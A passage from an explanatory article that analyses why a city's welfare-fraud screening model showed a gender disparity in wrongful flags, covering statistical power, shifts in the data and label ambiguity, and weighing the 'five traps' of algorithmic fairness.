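Chance could explain the 22% difference, but we can't judge how plausible that is without knowing how many people were wrongly flagged. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants. A 22% difference would then mean it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 18% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 30% of applicants instead, the same relative difference would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

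At the lower rate, a trial would need about 7,000 applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. The extra 12 months De Koning requested would have added roughly 4,800 to 6,400 applicants at the pilot's pace. That supports his request statistically, but a longer trial would also have put more applicants through needless investigations.

The applicants may also have changed. The tests used applications from 2021 and early 2022, and the people who applied in 2023 could have had different incomes, addresses or histories of claiming benefits. Or officials may have labelled cases differently once their decisions had consequences, since the city admitted that "worth investigating" was open to interpretation. The city could have checked this by asking several officials to judge the same cases without knowing the model's predictions.

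Lighthouse Reports also cautions that the city ran the calculations itself, because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, and that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. In addition, the pilot replaced caseworkers' screening, so there was no human screening at the same time to compare with the model.

None of the five traps fully explains the reversal. A ripple effect is possible if officials responded to the model's flags, but there is no evidence that applicants learned to game the model during a few months of testing. The unsuitable training data and the ambiguous label are problems within the data frame, the kind that ordinary statistical checks are meant to catch. The formalism trap describes the choice of metric well, but the model failed on the city's own metric.

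The solutionism trap fits the dispute over whether to start the project better than it fits the pilot's results. The city and the people it would investigate disagreed about the project's aim, and the city went ahead without resolving the disagreement. Even a successful pilot would not have answered the Participation Council's objection to using an algorithm on all applicants to look for the few who committed fraud.
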